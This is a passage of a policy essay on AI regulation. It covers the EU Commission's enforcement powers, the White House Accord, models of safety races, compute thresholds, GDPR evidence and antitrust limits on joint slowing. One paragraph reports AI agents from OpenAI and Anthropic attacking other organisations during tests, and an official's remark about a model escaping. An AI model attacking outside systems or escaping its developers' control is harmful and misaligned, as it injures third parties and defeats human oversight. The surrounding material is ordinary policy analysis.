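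The approach has two weaknesses for AI. It assumes the regulator will get another chance, whereas a company's first serious failure with a very dangerous model could be a catastrophe. For such models, the regulator should start with stronger measures, such as requiring tests before release. Escalation also gives officials a lot of discretion. A regulator that can jump from a phone call to a ban whenever it likes dominates the firms it oversees, so it should publish its criteria for moving a company up or down a step.

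### What the Commission has done with its powers

The European Commission has a pyramid of this kind for general-purpose AI models and has been able to use it since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer. On 11 September a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

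The threat of removal matters because the fines are fairly small for a large developer. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and 3 percent is about eleven days' revenue. A developer that expected a safety delay to cost it a month's sales would rather pay the fine. The formula is much harsher on small firms. The €15 million maximum applies to any firm with turnover below €500 million, and for a company with sales of €30 million it equals half a year's revenue. The Commission must keep actual fines proportionate, but a small firm's lawyers will still take the maximum into account.

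So far the Commission has relied on its milder powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes its supervision before August as very cooperative, and says the first formal letters went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the letters to 29 August and describes two sets. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among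 the recipients.

The Commission also demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations, after finding the information they had volunteered insufficient. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, some experts doubt that the Act covers attacks that began in a company's own tests, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model escaped and affected the European market. As of Hardwareluxx's report in October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

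The letters show that the Commission is using its powers, and companies have replied, but nobody has yet shown that the letters led a developer to make a model safer. The Commission has at least given weaker parties ways to start a case, including a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. A Polish software company could use that channel, but the June order gave Anthropic's customers no similar channel.

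### The White House Accord

The United States chose a promise from AI companies instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

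The Accord has no penalties and no supervising agency. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that it doesn't specify who qualifies as independent, how auditors should test or whether anyone must publish the findings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that the Accord puts off legislation, stating only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

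Under the five tests, a voluntary promise can hardly be used to oppress its signatories. But it leaves their power over everyone else intact, because a company that breaks it loses only reputation. The promise may still change how companies behave. OpenAI linked its November agreements with four outside evaluators to the Accord, though more than two weeks before signing it, the company had already pledged to embed evaluators.

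American companies also face existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating AI companies over how they disclose and contain incidents, and it can treat a broken public promise as deception. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the Accord's principles. A statute would give auditors' findings more force and could limit how officials used them. The Accord needs no such limits because it gives officials no powers.

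### When regulating a race helps

Stricter rules don't always make an industry better off. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) used a model to work out when such rules do. Cimpeanu and colleagues later built their simulations of connected developers on the same model. In it, pairs of developers race through W rounds towards a prize, B. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but have a probability p of losing everything they have gained. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more.

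If the race is short and the prize is much larger than the income along the way, the important cutoffs take only a few steps to derive. Two safe developers share the prize after W rounds, so each earns B/2W per round. Two unsafe ones finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1 − p)sB/2W. Both are better off safe if

(1 − p)s < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s.

When an unsafe developer meets a safe one, however, it takes the whole prize and earns (1 − p)sB/W, while the safe one gets almost nothing. A developer equally likely to meet either kind therefore does better by being safe only if

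3(1 − p)s < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

In Cimpeanu and colleagues' baseline, if unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, regulation helps when the risk from cutting corners is between 33 and 78 percent. In that range, developers cut corners even though doing so leaves them all worse off. Above 78 percent they choose safety anyway, so a rule changes little. Below 33 percent they gain more by taking the risk, and a rule that slows them down reduces what they earn. With more than two developers the upper cutoff rises, so regulation helps over a wider range.

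In a long race, steady income matters more than the distant prize, and safe behaviour usually spreads by itself. Han and colleagues find that developers in such a race can be too cautious and would sometimes be better off with less monitoring.

These conclusions depend on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers earn, so in their short race, speed is worth a 30 percent chance of disaster. They also study disasters that harm other developers, but not people outside the race. Suppose that each disaster also harms outsiders by h times what a safe developer earns. Safe development is then better for developers and outsiders combined if the chance of disaster, p, is above (s − 1)/(s + h). With s at 1.5 and h at 10, that cutoff is about 4 percent instead of 33. The developers ignore the outsiders' losses, so they still cut corners until p reaches 78 percent.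 The case for regulating dangerous models is therefore much stronger than the original cutoffs suggest. The warning about needless rules still applies to less dangerous systems, such as a program that books hospital appointments.

### Whether the Accord could slow anyone down

The Accord covers safety controls but not how fast companies develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines the consequences of that omission. In its model, three developers divide their compute among serving customers, safety research and research on stronger models during a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate programming and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time, but each developer considers only the part of the danger it adds that it would bear itself, and reaching the end of the period earlier improves its chance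 of commercial leadership.

The first row below is an assumption, and the paper calculates the rest from it.

| What the developers do | Compute spent on stronger models | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race, with 5% of compute for safety | 50% | 75% |
| One almost stops and the other two respond | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All three race, with 25% for safety | 75% | 54% |
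| A common rule delays them by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule sets whatever pace is best for the three | 0.06% | 6% |

The paper concludes that the Accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. Better audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety research. A fivefold increase in that research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, although the companies would cancel part of the gain by racing faster. One company would achieve a smaller reduction by almost stopping on its own. But the Accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research, so the increase may not happen.

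The best common rule in the model is impractical because it nearly halts research on stronger models and stretches an 18-month transition to 69 months. If the transition can be delayed by a year at most, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 percent. These numbers are a poor forecast. The model leaves out foreign competitors, and its starting risk of 75 percent is at the high end of expert opinion. Its measure of how much speed improves a company's chance of winning was also chosen so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. The results still give a reason to prefer a rule that binds every company over restraint by a single company.

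### Whom a threshold catches

A law that binds only powerful companies has to define which companies count as powerful. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue.

Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common estimate is six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses for each piece of text) times the number of pieces of training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet the model competed with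 the best American ones of its time. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold if its capabilities justify it, which brings in more of the dangerous models but leaves more to officials' judgement.

Revenue thresholds protect small companies, but a small company can build a dangerous model. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion, although it had no product. Even if it had trained a model above California's compute threshold, it would have been exempt from the duties that depend on revenue.

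Companies can also arrange their work to stay below a regulatory threshold. For example, they can train a small model on a larger one's answers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, so it could stay just below that amount. There is good evidence that firms do this under other regulations. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many French firms with 49 employees, just below the number at which several labour rules began to apply.

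A better law would use compute to decide which models someone must test, and the test results to decide which duties apply. That would make the duties harder to avoid, since a company can cut its training compute without making its model less dangerous. But the law would cost more to run, and the regulator would need competent testers.

### What data protection did to small firms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers the best evidence on whether strict technology rules help large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep large suppliers, so concentration among suppliers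 rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect on apps. They studied 4.1 million apps that were in Google's store between 2016 and 2019, and estimated that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones.

Defenders of the law can point out that the overall rise in supplier concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers. An app that left because it could not collect data lawfully may be no great loss, and neither study puts a value on the privacy people gained. Janssen and colleagues reply that nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of launches also removes some future successes. Their estimate is less certain than it looks, because the law affected so many apps at once that there was no clean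 comparison group.

Websites could be held responsible if their suppliers broke the law, so they probably saw well-known suppliers as safer. A hospital choosing an AI model may reason the same way and pick the developer with the most compliance documents, even if the law exempts smaller developers. Regulators could counter this by publishing standard documents that a small developer can complete in a few days.

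### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* makes this charge against the Accord. The Accord's signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight. If Congress turned the Accord into law, they would comply from the first day, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to build all of it. According to the blog, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also described the large developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

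Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If an audit system costs €2 million a year, it takes 0.01 percent of revenue at a company with sales of €20 billion and 10 percent at one with sales of €20 million. This is a reason to exempt small companies, as thresholds do, but not to leave large ones unregulated. A rule can also be useful even if it benefits some companies, as inspections that ground careless airlines benefit competitors with good mechanics.

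Companies can also capture regulation in a less noticed way, by persuading officials to ask too little of them. AI Central notes that the Accord demanded less than its signatories had publicly called for in September. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden competitors with paperwork, but it fits an industry that wants to appear regulated. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, suspects that talk of extinction may be partly marketing. She also says that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not sell it, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

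To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups access to the regulator's information, a part in negotiations and the same right to sue as the regulator. For AI, that could mean letting a patients' association or a group of small developers challenge a settlement between the Commission and Google. Such groups can have interests of their own, and some AI safety groups receive money from people connected to the industry, so the law should admit more than one group and require each to disclose its funding.

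### Competition law and joint slowing

If every company has to slow down together, competition law may prevent it. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace the development of frontier AI, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called xAI). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which reduced what customers get for their money. Their central argument is that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

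The subscribers have a strong precedent. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers said that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court ruled that they could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. But the subscribers still have to prove an agreement, and their main evidence is that rival executives publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared.

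The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), and they do not object to companies asking the government for rules (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). American law also tolerates rivals developing shared technical standards more readily than rivals fixing prices, so an agreement on how to test a model for hacking skills would be much easier to defend than one on when to release it. But Crowell & Moring warn that the Accord's promise of regular meetings between its signatories may raise competition concerns.

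Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes new legislation and regulatory guidance as ways to let developers coordinate on safety. Amodei wrote that the government would not need to take part in the conversations. This is the weakest part of his proposal, because if the companies met alone, their customers would have to trust them not to discuss prices or divide up the market.

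Competition law also protects people from domination. Customers can refuse one developer's terms only if another might offer better ones, and an agreement between the leading developers could take that choice away. A statute could let these developers slow down together while preserving customers' choice. It would state which test results trigger a pause, require a government official to attend the developers' meetings, forbid them from discussing prices, and expire after a year unless legislators renewed it. Customers and smaller developers could challenge a pause in court, and the leading developers could challenge an official who prolonged one without evidence.
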